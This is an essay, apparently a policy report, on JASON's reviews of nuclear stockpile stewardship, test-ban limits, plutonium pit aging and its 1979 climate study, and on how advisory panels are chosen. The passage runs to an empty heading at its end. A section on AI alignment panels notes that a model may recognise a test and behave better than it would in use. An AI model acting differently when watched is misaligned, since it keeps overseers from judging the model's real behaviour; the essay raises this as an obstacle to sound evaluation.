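The Department of Energy planned to simulate warheads on computers and check the simulations against old test results and new laboratory experiments. It asked JASON whether this program would produce good science, keep skilled people in weapons work, and maintain confidence in the weapons. *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship* (Drell, Callan and colleagues, 1994) concluded that a strong program was essential under a test ban.

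JASON supported a machine at Los Alamos that would take X-ray pictures of a mock primary as it imploded, and recommended adding a second X-ray beam, for about $37 million, to show the implosion from another angle. It wanted inspectors to look for cracks and other deterioration in the warheads the country was already dismantling. It also wanted a national archive of every past test, because the weapons' designers were starting to retire.

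The Jasons opposed *hydronuclear* tests, which have a nuclear yield equal to a few pounds of TNT. They thought such tests would reveal too little to justify the cost and the harm to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But they acknowledged in a footnote that the consequences of going ten years without underground tests were hard to foresee.

Mello doubted Drell's independence because of his ties to the department, which were partly financial. Drell's employer, the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, received about $180 million a year from it. The Jasons' endorsement of the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore for fusion experiments, most deserved this suspicion. They called it the most scientifically valuable part of the program. It cost $3.5 billion, and none of its fusion experiments produced more energy than the lasers put in until 2022. The Jasons praised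 the laser largely for its science and its power to attract good scientists, and the department had not asked them whether the weapons needed it. Physicists may also be poorly placed to judge whether a big new laser should be built, because their own field benefits from it.

### What a very small test could show, 1995

By 1995 governments were negotiating a comprehensive test ban, and the nuclear powers disagreed about how large an explosion it should allow. The United States wanted an exception for hydronuclear tests, and some Pentagon officials wanted one for tests of several hundred tons. The Department of Energy asked JASON how much each size of test would add to confidence in the weapons.

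*The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing* (Garwin, 1995) reports that Drell recruited four veterans of the weapons laboratories as full members of the study. Two had designed primaries, one had designed secondaries, and the fourth had run Sandia's work on fuses and other non-nuclear parts. Garwin, another member of the study, had worked on the first hydrogen bomb. This experience would have made it hard to dismiss the panel as professors second-guessing the people who built the bombs.

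In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) reviewed each type of weapon that the United States planned to keep. They had results from more than 1,000 nuclear tests, including about 150 on modern types in the previous 20 years. They had high confidence in the current weapons, and then considered what tests of each size could add.

| Nuclear yield | What the test would examine | JASON's judgment |
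|---|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds of TNT (hydronuclear) | Whether an accidental detonation of the explosive could produce a nuclear yield | No present or expected need |
| Up to 100 tons | The chain reaction before boosting | A partial and possibly misleading guide |
| About 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites and begins to burn | Some value, but only if the tests never stop |
| Above about 10,000 tons | The full primary, and ignition of the secondary | Possibly necessary to certify the repair of a very serious fault |

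The case for small tests was strongest at a yield of 500 tons. Supporters argued that if boosting began properly, designers could extrapolate to the full yield with some confidence. The Jasons accepted this, but pointed out that the weapons would need new parts for as long as the country kept them. A few years of tests would improve the theory but could not show whether a primary rebuilt 20 years later would work. The government would have to keep testing indefinitely, which is incompatible with a comprehensive ban.

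Garwin added that a 500-ton test might measure the wrong thing. A bad primary could pass if the start of boosting was less sensitive to a fault than the full explosion was. If the start of boosting was more sensitive, a good primary could fail, and the laboratories might redesign it and then need a full-scale test of the new design.

The Jasons also reviewed the past faults that the laboratories had needed nuclear tests to resolve. Most had come from incomplete or inadequate design work, partly because designers then knew less and had weaker computers. The Jasons were persuaded that the laboratories had since corrected these faults.

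JASON concluded that the United States could accept a permanent ban on nuclear tests, provided it kept the standard treaty right to withdraw if its "supreme national interest" required it. In reaching this conclusion, JASON assumed that the country would not design new nuclear weapons.

### How much the study influenced the test ban

The study group had agreed on its conclusions by July 16, 1995. Over the next few weeks Drell briefed senior civilian and military officials and the heads of the three weapons laboratories. On August 4 a senator read part of the summary aloud to argue for spending $50 million on hydronuclear tests. By Garwin's account, the senator took it out of context. The Energy Department released the whole summary the same day. On August 11 Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size.

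Clinton's decision also resembled JASON's advice in substance. Robert Bell, a National Security Council official, explained the decision in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). The Pentagon had wanted the right to conduct 500-ton tests if a critical weapon developed a fundamental problem in the next ten years. Clinton chose instead to rely on the withdrawal clause. JASON's analysis suggests this was the better protection, because repairing such a problem might take a test of more than 10,000 tons, which the Pentagon's exception would not have allowed.

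But Bell never mentioned JASON. He said the chances of negotiating a 500-ton limit were very remote, and that France had apparently accepted a limit of zero the day before. Clinton cited assurances from O'Leary and the laboratory directors. The Jasons had also opposed hydronuclear tests in November 1994, but the government kept its exception for them for another nine months. JASON's advice was clearly not enough by itself. It probably helped by making it hard to argue that small tests were technically necessary, and Drell's briefings may have made the laboratory directors more willing to give their assurances. Records of those briefings would be the best evidence.

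*Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, noted that Drell had changed sides and complained that his reasons were unclear and that JASON had hedged. JASON had indeed hedged, by saying that 500-ton tests could add to confidence. According to von Hippel, Drell had argued for testing in 1993 as a way to win political support for a treaty, which partly explains why he changed sides. The United States signed the treaty in 1996, but in 1999 the treaty failed to win even a majority in the Senate, where doubts about the weapons' reliability were one of several objections.

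### Margins and uncertainties

Without tests, the laboratories needed a consistent way to say how sure they were that a weapon would work. They adopted a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, and *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) used it to check the laboratories' estimates. The margin, M, is roughly how far the primary's expected yield exceeds the minimum needed to ignite the secondary. The uncertainty, U, is the total likely error in that comparison, from measurements, simulations and differences between individual weapons. To be confident in a weapon, the laboratories need M/U to be well above 1. If it is close to 1, an ordinary error could mean that the weapon fails.

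Suppose a primary should yield 10 kilotons (the equivalent of 10,000 tons of TNT) and the secondary needs at least 7, so M is 3 kilotons. The designers think their estimate could be off by 1.5 kilotons, so U is 1.5 and M/U is 2. If the primary falls short by the full 1.5 kilotons, it still yields 8.5 and the weapon works.

Then somebody discovers that the simulation is less accurate for old plutonium than the designers had thought. U doubles to 3 kilotons, and M/U falls to 1. The primary might now yield only 7 kilotons, the bare minimum, and any further error could make the weapon fail. The designers can no longer be confident in the weapon, even though the weapon itself hasn't changed.

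The method also gives a pit's lifetime, which ends when M falls to U. In the simplest case, M falls by a steady amount S each year and U stays the same, so the lifetime is (M − U)/S, using today's values of M and U. If the invented primary's margin falls by 0.01 kilotons a year, its lifetime is (3 − 1.5)/0.01, or 150 years, but doubling the uncertainty to 3 kilotons reduces that to zero.

The result is least reliable when the margin is small. If M were 1.6 kilotons and U were 1.5, the pit's estimated lifetime would be 10 years, but if another analyst put U at 1.4, it would be 20. Hemley and colleagues warned that for weapons with low margins, different ways of handling errors would give different lifetimes.

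The laboratories can improve the ratio by reducing U through experiments or by increasing M. In 1995 JASON suggested increasing M by adjusting the boost gas or replacing it more often. In 2019 it reported that changes to the gas were under way or complete for the primaries in the stockpile. This is decent evidence that the laboratories took the advice, though they may have had the same idea themselves.

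Analysts can include in U only the errors they have thought of, so the method works best where they understand the physics well enough to list most of what could go wrong.

### How long a plutonium pit lasts, 2006

Plutonium is radioactive, and its decay slowly damages the pit. NNSA, the agency that maintains the warheads, told Los Alamos and Livermore to estimate how long the main types of pit would last, and asked JASON whether the estimates were scientifically valid. The Jasons reviewed the laboratories' work in stages from 2004 to 2006, without measuring any plutonium themselves, and a public version of their report came out in January 2007.

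Designers had test-fired pits of various ages before 1992, and the records contained no evidence of aging that would harm performance within a century. The laboratories had also made plutonium age faster by adding plutonium-238, which decays quickly, and had simulated how changes in the metal would affect a primary.

Decay was the easiest part of aging to calculate. About 0.5 percent of the metal in a pit is plutonium-241, which decays into americium with a half-life of 14.4 years. If decay were the only change, pits would last from several hundred to more than a thousand years. Radiation can also make metals swell with tiny holes, as it does in nuclear reactors, but nobody had found this in the plutonium alloy that most pits contain, and theory suggested it wouldn't happen. The Jasons were less sure how aging affected the metal's strength. Aged plutonium was stronger when researchers deformed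 it slowly, but nobody knew whether this mattered at the speed of an implosion.

The Jasons concluded that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" and that there were clear remedies for the rest. The laboratories estimated that most pits would last at least 85 years, as NNSA announced in November 2006. Later accounts often got JASON's number wrong. Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores* attributed the 85 years to JASON, and cited a 2008 memo in which the secretaries of energy and defense gave a range of 85 to 100. All of these figures are minimums, so 100 years means that the reviewers found no credible reason for a pit to fail sooner, not that they expected it to fail then.

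### Do small changes add up? The 2009 review

By 2009 the laboratories were extending warheads' lives by replacing parts before they wore out. Each new part could make a warhead slightly different from the one designers had tested. NNSA asked JASON whether these changes were adding up to a risk, and how this approach compared with reusing parts from other warheads or building replacements.

JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP) Executive Summary* (2009) reported "no evidence" that accumulated changes to the warheads had increased the risk to certification. JASON concluded that similar life-extension work could keep the warheads in service for decades. The government had modified the military requirements for some warheads to keep them certified, but JASON attributed this to a better understanding of how the weapons had always performed. It also warned that the weapons inspection program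 was becoming inadequate and that the laboratories were in danger of losing expertise.

Representative Michael Turner, an Ohio Republican, thought the study gave no confidence that the weapons could last under a test ban, according to Arms Control Today's *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades*. He asked the three laboratory directors for their views and published their answers. *Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary* (Lugo, 2010) reports that the Los Alamos director broadly agreed with JASON but thought people were misinterpreting the public summary. The Livermore director thought that, without the classified discussion, the findings understated the risks.

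Hunter (2010), the Sandia director, went through JASON's findings one by one in *Response to Request Regarding JASON Report on Life Extension Options*. He accepted several but denied that the main one applied to a warhead's non-nuclear parts. He did not believe the stockpile could last for decades without modern replacements for those parts. His criticism was fair, because JASON had defined "warhead" to include them.

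The Arms Control Association's *National Lab Directors Respond to JASON Report* concluded that none of the letters contradicted JASON's fundamental finding. That seems right for the nuclear parts, but Hunter plainly rejected the finding as a statement about whole warheads. Outsiders could not check the summary against the secret report, but they could see where the people responsible for the weapons disagreed with JASON. Most JASON studies did not allow them to see this.

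### The 2019 letter and the argument over new pits

A Senate committee asked for another full study of plutonium aging, but this was too much work for one summer, so JASON wrote a short letter instead. The letter was one of the three studies that NNSA bought when it rescued the group in 2019. NNSA sent it to Congress in April 2020 (NNSA, 2020).

The Jasons saw no "impending issues" with the weapons. But they warned that the simulations might not be valid for old pits, which would mean U was larger than the laboratories thought. They said the laboratories had given aging too little priority over the previous decade. They also urged the government to resume pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible," because the facilities would take a long time to build and the stockpile would contain some eighty-year-old pits even in the best case.

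*Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang 2026) reports that NNSA used the letter to help justify its plan to make at least 80 pits a year. NNSA had adopted that plan in 2018, before the letter. In their public letter, the Jasons supported having a factory but recommended no particular number of pits, and they did not shorten the lifetime estimates from 2006.

JASON finished the full study, *Plutonium Aging*, in March 2026. It reported that researchers had begun to see some effects of aging after 2010, but that the plutonium appeared to be "aging slowly" and the changes did not call the weapons' present performance into question. The public summary gave no new lifetime, and JASON expected updated margins and uncertainties for each weapon by fiscal year 2030. JASON also advised caution with statistical studies of old test data collected for purposes other than detecting aging.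 This caveat is significant because the old tests were an important part of the evidence in 2006.

NNSA first released JASON's two-page summary in July with all its findings blacked out, citing the same exemption for internal deliberations that the Department of Agriculture had used to withhold the crop report. It released the summary's text on August 7 but kept the full report secret.

The summary soon became part of the debate over pit production. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists introduced *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) by saying that NNSA was trying to fix a problem "that elite scientists say doesn't exist." This slightly overstates JASON's view, because JASON also recommended establishing the ability to make pits in case aging caused trouble later. But it described nothing like an emergency. Officials hoped to make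 100 pits at Los Alamos by 2028, and NNSA had a placeholder cost of $25 billion for a second plant in South Carolina. JASON's findings support building the capacity carefully much more than rushing it.

A separate debate about whether to resume test explosions revived in late 2025, when the US president said that Russia and China were testing nuclear weapons. NIPP's *Proceedings* (2025), from a defense policy institute, cites the State Department's conclusion that Russia had conducted tests with some nuclear yield since 1996. The department had concerns about China's activities but did not reach the same conclusion. JASON's studies don't settle this debate, because the Jasons asked whether existing American weapons needed explosive tests, and a president might want to test to match a rival or develop a new design. For the existing weapons, in 2026 they advised speeding up *subcritical* experiments,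 which use plutonium but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction.

### What made these reviews credible, and what AI alignment has

Nobody has exploded one of these warheads to check JASON's conclusions, so the reviews are credible but unproven. Their credibility depended largely on conditions that JASON did not create and that a panel on AI alignment could not assume it would have.

The Jasons had decades of test data on designs that hardly changed, so a test from 1980 was still useful in 2006. AI developers can test a model thousands of times a day, and no treaty stops them, so an alignment panel would have far more data than JASON did. But much of that data would be about models the Pentagon was about to replace, since it wants new ones within 30 days of their release. The tests may also mislead, because an AI model, unlike a warhead, may recognize a test and behave better than it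 would in use.

The Jasons and the weapons designers also agreed on the basic physics. They could express what a primary had to do as a yield, and they knew how fast plutonium decayed, so they could argue about the size of M and U. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory. They can count how often a model disobeys instructions in a test and set a limit, but U would have to include the chance that the model acts differently when the stakes are real. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate that chance, and a ratio of M to U that left it out would look precise but be of little use.

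Access is easier to arrange. The government owned the warheads, and JASON members with clearances could see the designs and test records. Companies own the frontier AI models, but the Pentagon could make access for outside reviewers a condition of purchase. Reviewers would need the model itself, its training records and the developer's own test results, including unfavorable ones.

The weapons laboratories also had to respond to JASON's criticism. They depended on government money, and when a congressman asked their directors for a response, he received three replies. An AI company with many other customers could more easily ignore a critical report, though a contract could require it to reply in writing to each finding.

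A determined buyer could therefore get the access and the answers by contract, but not the missing theory. Until researchers develop that theory, an alignment panel could not responsibly give the kind of assurance about a model that JASON gave about plutonium pits in 2006. The panel could still work out what passing each proposed test would prove, as JASON did in 1995.

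## JASON's 1979 warning about carbon dioxide and climate

In the late 1970s the Jasons worked out how burning coal, oil and gas would change the climate over the next century. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) reports that JASON's first climate study had no sponsor. Several members were interested in the subject and held a two-day meeting in the spring of 1977 at an atmospheric research center in Boulder, Colorado. The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald, who had been IDA's executive vice president during the Vietnam War, led the work with the physicist Henry Abarbanel.

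Eleven Jasons wrote up the results of their 1978 summer study in *The Long Term Impact of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide on Climate* (MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues, 1979). In it, they thanked a long list of specialists and admitted that each of them knew far more about the field than the Jasons did. The unclassified report lists the Department of Energy as its client, so the department had evidently agreed to pay by then, even if it hadn't proposed the question.

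### A climate model built by physicists

Carbon dioxide absorbs some of the infrared radiation that the Earth's surface gives off, so adding more to the air warms the surface. By 1979 most atmospheric scientists accepted this, but they disagreed about how much warming to expect. Specialists were simulating the motion of the whole atmosphere on large computers, while the Jasons worked from basic physics.

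They began by assuming that outgoing infrared balances incoming sunlight at every point on Earth. In one version of this calculation, the air absorbed all infrared wavelengths equally, and doubling the carbon dioxide warmed the surface by 2.8°C. Another version, which gave 3.8°C, split the infrared into nine bands because carbon dioxide absorbs some wavelengths much more strongly than others.

Abarbanel then built the JASON Climate Model, in which the air and oceans also carry heat from the equator toward the poles. Snow and ice reflect sunlight, so when warming melts them, the darker surface underneath absorbs more heat and warms further. In this model, doubling carbon dioxide warmed the world by 2.4°C on average, but the equator by only 0.7°C and the poles by 10 to 12°C.

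The most detailed computer simulation of the time gave an average warming of 2.9°C, and 8 to 20°C at high latitudes. The Jasons took the similar averages as a sign that the balance of radiation mostly controls the Earth's average temperature, regardless of the winds. They also acknowledged that their model handled clouds poorly and ignored the differences between the northern and southern hemispheres.

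Many climate scientists considered the model too simple and dismissed it as a "little physics project," according to Nierenberg and colleagues. The Jasons wanted to simplify the problem further by showing that biology didn't matter, but three biologists talked them out of it. Soils seemed to hold about five times as much carbon as the atmosphere, and nobody knew how much of that carbon could escape.

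### How the forecasts have held up

The Jasons expected carbon dioxide to double by about 2035, from its level at the time of 332 parts per million (ppm) to 664 ppm. They assumed that fuel use would keep growing by 4.3 percent a year, as it had for 30 years, and that half the carbon would stay in the air. If growth slowed after 2000, they thought the doubling would come between 2040 and 2060.

Carbon dioxide averaged about 425 ppm in 2024 at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, the source of the measurements the Jasons used. It had risen by about 2.6 ppm a year over the previous decade. At that rate, it would reach JASON's doubled level of 664 ppm in (664 − 425)/2.6, or 92 years, around 2116. Scientists now usually measure doubling from the preindustrial level of about 280 ppm, and carbon dioxide would reach 560 ppm in (560 − 425)/2.6, or 52 years, around 2076. Both dates would be earlier if the yearly rise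 kept growing, but JASON's date of 2035 was still decades too soon by either definition.

The Jasons overestimated how much fuel the world would burn. At their assumed growth rate of 4.3 percent a year, the world would have released 14.4 billion tons of carbon in 2000, but it released about 7 billion. Their rule that half the carbon stays in the air was much more accurate. From 1979 to 2024, people burned fuel containing roughly 350 billion tons of carbon. Half of that is 175 billion tons, enough to raise the carbon dioxide concentration by about 83 ppm, from 332 to 415. The measured concentration in 2024 was only 10 ppm higher.

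The warming forecast also looks good. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, so the expected warming is S × log₂(C/C₀), where S is the warming per doubling, C is the concentration now and C₀ is the concentration at the start. With JASON's 2.4°C for S, a rise from 280 to 425 ppm gives 2.4 × 0.60, or about 1.4°C. The long-term warming since the late nineteenth century is also about 1.4°C. The match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out methane and other gases, which have added to the warming, as well as air pollution and the slow heating of the oceans, which have held it back. Climate scientists now put the warming from a doubling closer to 3°C.

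Fuel use grew more slowly than the Jasons assumed, so the warming is also arriving later than they expected. Their forecast of a 2 to 3°C rise by the middle of this century now looks too high. They were right that the Arctic would warm several times faster than the rest of the world. Antarctica has warmed much less than the Arctic, a difference their model could not show, and the tropics have warmed more than the model implied.

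### From JASON to the National Academy of Sciences

The Jasons warned that any change in climate would cause stress, and possibly disaster, in some parts of the world. They worried especially about the West Antarctic ice sheet, which rests on ground below sea level behind floating ice shelves. If those shelves melted, the sheet might lose a third to a half of its volume within 100 years. Losing all of it would raise the seas by five meters. The Jasons recommended a large research program and the "continued attention of policy-makers," but they did not ask the government to burn less fuel.

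President Carter wanted to spend $88 billion on making liquid fuel from coal and shale, to reduce the country's dependence on foreign oil. By JASON's figures, fuel made from coal released one and a half to two times as much carbon as ordinary oil for the same energy. MacDonald, acting on his own, argued against subsidizing this fuel in the Washington Post and briefed many officials on JASON's findings. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Public Policy Implications of the Charney Report*, JASON's study and these briefings helped prompt the National Academy of Sciences to write its own reports.

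Nierenberg and colleagues say that Senator Abraham Ribicoff noticed MacDonald's article and asked the Academy for advice. In the Academy's own account, the request came from the White House science office. Perhaps both asked. In July 1979 nine scientists led by Jule Charney, a meteorologist at MIT, met for five days in Woods Hole, Massachusetts. They considered only how well anyone could predict the effect on climate if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule.

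In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. They looked for an overlooked effect that would make the warming negligible and found none. They also thought the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades, in which case much more warming would be inevitable by the time anyone noticed it. Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's climate board, wrote in the foreword that a wait-and-see policy "may mean waiting until it is too late."

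The Charney group broadly supported JASON's conclusion but not its method. The group calculated that doubled carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts of extra heat per square meter. It warned that crude estimates of this figure could be far off and cited JASON's report as an example. JASON's model may therefore have reached a reasonable average partly because its errors canceled out.

The White House science office asked for a further study that October, before examining Charney's. In April 1980 its director, Frank Press, objected angrily to a draft by another White House office that emphasized the dangers. He called the hazards "so speculative and uncertain" that it was wrong to alarm the public during an energy crisis. In June Carter signed the Energy Security Act, which set up a corporation to produce two million barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1992 and required the Academy to study how burning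 such fuel would affect the climate.

### Did the 1983 report play down the danger?

The National Academy of Sciences gave the study to a committee under William Nierenberg, who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and was one of the eleven Jasons behind the 1979 report. The committee lost most of a year waiting for money. Its report, *Changing Climate* (1983), ran to nearly 500 pages.

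The economists William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe wrote the chapter on future emissions. JASON had mostly extended a trend, but Nordhaus and Yohe gave low, medium and high values to factors such as population, economic growth and the ease of switching fuels, ran many combinations, and worked out how likely each outcome was. They argued that a single best guess leaves policymakers with too few options, while a list of possible futures without probabilities leads to endless argument. In their average case, carbon dioxide would reach 600 ppm around 2070. This still looks a little early at the current pace, but it was a much better forecast than JASON's.

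Other chapters were also less alarming than JASON's report. The oceanographer Roger Revelle expected the seas to rise by about 70 centimeters in 100 years, and specialists he consulted thought the West Antarctic ice sheet was very unlikely to disappear in less than 200 years. The committee recommended more research but no immediate change in energy policy. Nierenberg summed up its attitude as "concern, but not panic." The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had published a more alarming report two days earlier, and the Reagan administration used Nierenberg's report to dismiss it.

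In 2008 the historian Naomi Oreskes, with Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell, accused Nierenberg of deliberately playing down the danger. They argued that by 1980 scientists were coming to agree that the world should limit carbon dioxide. In their account, Nierenberg thought people would easily adapt to a warmer climate, so he wrote a summary that favored the economists on his committee over the physical scientists. They also suggested that his conservative politics helped him get the job.

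Nicolas Nierenberg and colleagues answered them in 2010. Nicolas is William's son, so he had a personal reason to defend him, but the reply relies on minutes and letters that other historians can check. In 1979, a year before Reagan's election, the Academy chose William Nierenberg to lead its early work on the question. The committee included economists because Congress had asked about social and economic effects. Jesse Ausubel, a staff member, drafted the summary, and William Nierenberg edited it.

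Oreskes and her co-authors said that Nierenberg had no evidence for the summary's reassuring statement that warming was more likely to fall in the lower part of the estimated range. Nierenberg's defenders traced the statement to the committee's panel on detecting climate change. That panel had reasoned that if the preindustrial carbon dioxide level was well below 300 ppm, the world should already have warmed more than it had, unless doubling carbon dioxide causes less than about 3°C of warming or something else was cooling the Earth. The panel's reasoning was sound enough for 1983.

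More than 20 people reviewed the draft, and most liked the summary. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who promoted nuclear power, complained that the whole report gave the impression of "let's cool it." Another reviewer thought it wasn't reassuring enough. John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, recalled no objections from members to the final text, though he was also defending his own work. The defenders could not find the draft that the reviewers read or the committee's reply to them, so nobody can tell how much the criticism changed the report.

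The defenders understate how worried JASON had been. They write that it "specifically refrained" from commenting on social and economic effects. But the Jasons had said that droughts like the 1930s Dust Bowl could threaten farming on three continents, and that population shifts could be "highly disruptive."

Oreskes and her co-authors did not prove that Nierenberg overrode his colleagues, but their criticism of the report's tone was stronger. The committee's scientists could estimate how fast the seas would rise, but whether to wait before acting was a judgment about how much risk to accept. Readers could easily mistake that judgment for a scientific finding, and the Reagan administration had good reason to encourage the mistake.

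### Jasons on both sides

*The Long Term Impacts of Increasing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Levels* (MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues, 1980) was a follow-up to the 1979 report by a larger team that included Nierenberg, Freeman Dyson and William Happer. Members of the team later disagreed sharply about climate policy. MacDonald kept pressing the government to take the problem seriously. Nierenberg helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that opposed limits on emissions. In 1979 the Jasons had thanked Dyson for his "deep concern" about rising carbon dioxide, but by the 2000s he was calling the alarm about global warming exaggerated. Happer told Congress that more carbon dioxide would be good for the world.

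Speaking of "JASON's view" on climate policy is therefore misleading, because the group as a whole never held one. Some of its members signed a set of calculations at one time, and people who agree on a calculation can disagree about what to do. They can also change their minds about the science, as Dyson seems to have done. A politician who quotes a famous Jason on climate is quoting one scientist, and should not claim the authority of a group that worked through the problem together. JASON's habit of avoiding policy probably made it easier for these men to write a report together, but it also left each of them free to say later what the report meant.

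### Why the warning changed so little

Officials heard the warning, and *The Carbon Dioxide Problem* (Abarbanel, Chamberlain and colleagues, 1980) reviewed the Energy Department's research on the subject. But no agency was responsible for limiting carbon dioxide. The Energy Department was studying the gas while the administration promoted coal. In a 1980 article about the plan to triple coal burning by 1995, the EPA's deputy head discussed water quality and acid rain without mentioning carbon dioxide.

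Nothing forced a decision on carbon dioxide, either. In 1993 Energy Secretary O'Leary had to decide about nuclear tests because Congress had set a date for ending them. The Jasons, by contrast, put serious climate change at least 50 years away, so an official could always reasonably ask for another study. The economist Thomas Schelling, who led a small Academy panel in 1980, wrote, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." He was right that scientists would learn a great deal, but learning more did not oblige anyone to act, and carbon dioxide kept building up.

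The remedies also looked expensive or impractical. The Jasons considered freezing the carbon dioxide from chimneys into dry ice and sinking it in the ocean, or piping it into giant greenhouses to feed plants. They concluded that nuclear or solar power would be cheaper. Planting forests would store carbon only temporarily and would need too much land and water. The EPA calculated in 1983 that banning coal and shale oil worldwide from 2000 would cut the warming it projected for 2100 from about 5°C to 3.5°C, but it thought no government could impose such a ban.

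One remedy, declining to subsidize synthetic fuel, would have saved the government money. MacDonald urged it, but Congress approved the subsidies anyway. The lack of a cheap remedy therefore explains only part of the inaction. Many officials cared more about the energy crisis, which voters could already feel. The synthetic fuel program had collapsed by the time the Academy reported in 1983, mainly because oil had become cheaper.

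Advisers can tie a warning to a decision, even though they can't create a responsible agency or a cheap technology. The Jasons might have named a concentration of carbon dioxide, or a measured rise in temperature, at which the government should stop subsidizing the dirtiest fuels. Such a threshold would still have been useful after their forecast of fuel use proved wrong, because it would not depend on a date. A panel warning the Pentagon about misaligned AI could do this more easily, because the Pentagon decides which models it buys and could agree in advance which test results would stop a purchase.

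## How self-selected panels compare with appointed boards and federally funded research centers

JASON supplies only a small part of the Pentagon's scientific advice. The department also appoints its own advisory boards and pays federally funded research centers (FFRDCs) to employ full-time analysts. For some questions it turns to the National Academies, a private nonprofit that assembles committees of volunteer experts. In January 2026 the Pentagon merged its two main technical boards into the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board (STIB).

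| | JASON | Appointed board (STIB) | FFRDC (RAND's defense center) | National Academies committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the people | Current members | The defense secretary or the deputy | The center, which hires its own staff | The Academies, after inviting public comment |
| Who sets the questions | The sponsor, after talks with JASON | The secretary, the deputy or the research under secretary, in writing | The Pentagon offices that pay | The sponsor and the Academies, in a public statement of task |
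| Who can remove them | JASON's leaders; the Pentagon can also let the whole contract lapse | The secretary or the deputy | The center's managers; the Pentagon can also decline to renew the contract | The Academies |
| Staff and budget | About 70 part-time members; about $7 million a year in 2019 | Up to 40 unpaid members and 3 staff; about $7.1 million a year | Full-time researchers; a single task order worth $452.5 million | Unpaid volunteers with Academies staff; a separate payment for each study |
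| Access to secrets | Yes | Yes | Yes, often including companies' confidential data | Sometimes, if members have clearances |
| Publication | The sponsor decides | Open meetings and records, except on classified matters | Many public reports, after the sponsor's review | Normally, apart from classified parts |

### What the advisory committee law covers

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly because it worried that industry representatives were advising officials in private. The act covers any group that an agency has "established or utilized" to get advice, unless all the members are federal employees. Such a committee needs a public charter and a "fairly balanced" membership. The agency must announce the committee's meetings, open them to the public unless a legal exception applies, and let people read the committee's papers. A federal official must attend each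 meeting. The committee normally expires after two years unless the agency renews it.

The word "utilized" in the Federal Advisory Committee Act could cover almost anyone whose report an official reads, so the courts narrowed it. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), a federal appeals court held that the act did not apply to an expert panel that a federation of biology societies had set up under a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, because the contractor had created the panel and the agency did not control it. Federal regulations now similarly exempt any group that a contractor creates, provided the executive branch doesn't actually manage or control it.

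JASON fits that description. MITRE holds the contract, the Jasons pick one another, and no federal official runs their meetings, so JASON doesn't have to announce its meetings or publish a list of its members. The exemption also gives the Pentagon a legal reason not to interfere with how JASON selects members. If DARPA had forced its three candidates on JASON in 2002, someone suing for access to JASON's meetings could have argued more convincingly that the government controlled the group.

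Members of appointed boards face stricter conflict-of-interest rules than Jasons do. They count as part-time government employees, so working on a specific matter that affects their own finances is a crime unless they get a waiver. Jasons work for a contractor, so this law does not apply to them, and they follow whatever conflict rules their contract contains. But the law mostly covers decisions about particular companies or a narrow group of them, so a board member who invests in AI companies can usually still advise the Pentagon on broad questions, such as how quickly it should adopt AI.

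### How secretaries replace their advisers

A defense secretary can dismiss most of the department's outside advisers with one memo, and two recent secretaries have done so. In late 2020 the outgoing Trump administration replaced members of the Defense Business Board, which advises on management. The Federation of American Scientists complained that the administration was appointing "political allies or persons of dubious qualifications." Early in 2021 President Biden's defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, dismissed every board member he had the power to remove, hundreds of people, and ordered a review of the boards. The dismissals removed the late Trump appointees but also scientists with no connection to them, and left many boards without members for months.

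In April 2025, after a 45-day review, Pete Hegseth also ordered the dismissal of members of the reviewed Pentagon advisory boards, except boards whose members are appointed by the president or Congress. *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members* (Maher, 2025) quotes his explanation that "we require fresh thinking to drive bold changes." The Jasons kept working and finished their study of plutonium in March 2026.

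Presidential appointment gives little extra protection. In April 2026, members of the National Science Board, which Congress created in 1950 to guide the National Science Foundation, received emails ending their terms immediately, according to OPB's *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (2026).

A new secretary may have decent reasons to change advisers, because secretaries will ignore a board they distrust and are more likely to listen to people they chose. Dismissal also costs the members little money, since most are unpaid and have other careers. The greater loss is probably continuity. Long-serving Jasons can remind officials that their predecessors tried the same idea and failed, which a board that starts again every four years can't do.

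The secretary's power to choose board members threatens their independence more than the power to dismiss them. In July 2026 Hegseth named 15 members of the Defense Policy Board, which advises on strategy (sUAS News, *Department of War Establishes New Defense Policy Board*, 2026). One is Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI and defense companies. In September Hegseth made himself chair of a new board on homeland defense (Seck, *Hegseth to chair Pentagon's new Homeland Defense advisory board*, 2026). Its members may be knowledgeable, but they can hardly give him independent advice at meetings he runs.

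Officials don't always appoint political allies to advisory boards. In July, the Air Force added 14 people to its Scientific Advisory Board, including some from Iowa State University, Sandia and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory (Smith, 2026, *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members*). Others came from the defense company RTX or had been senior managers at Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Members from industry know how companies build weapons, which few professors do, but many have worked for firms that sell to the Air Force.

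### The merged board of 2026

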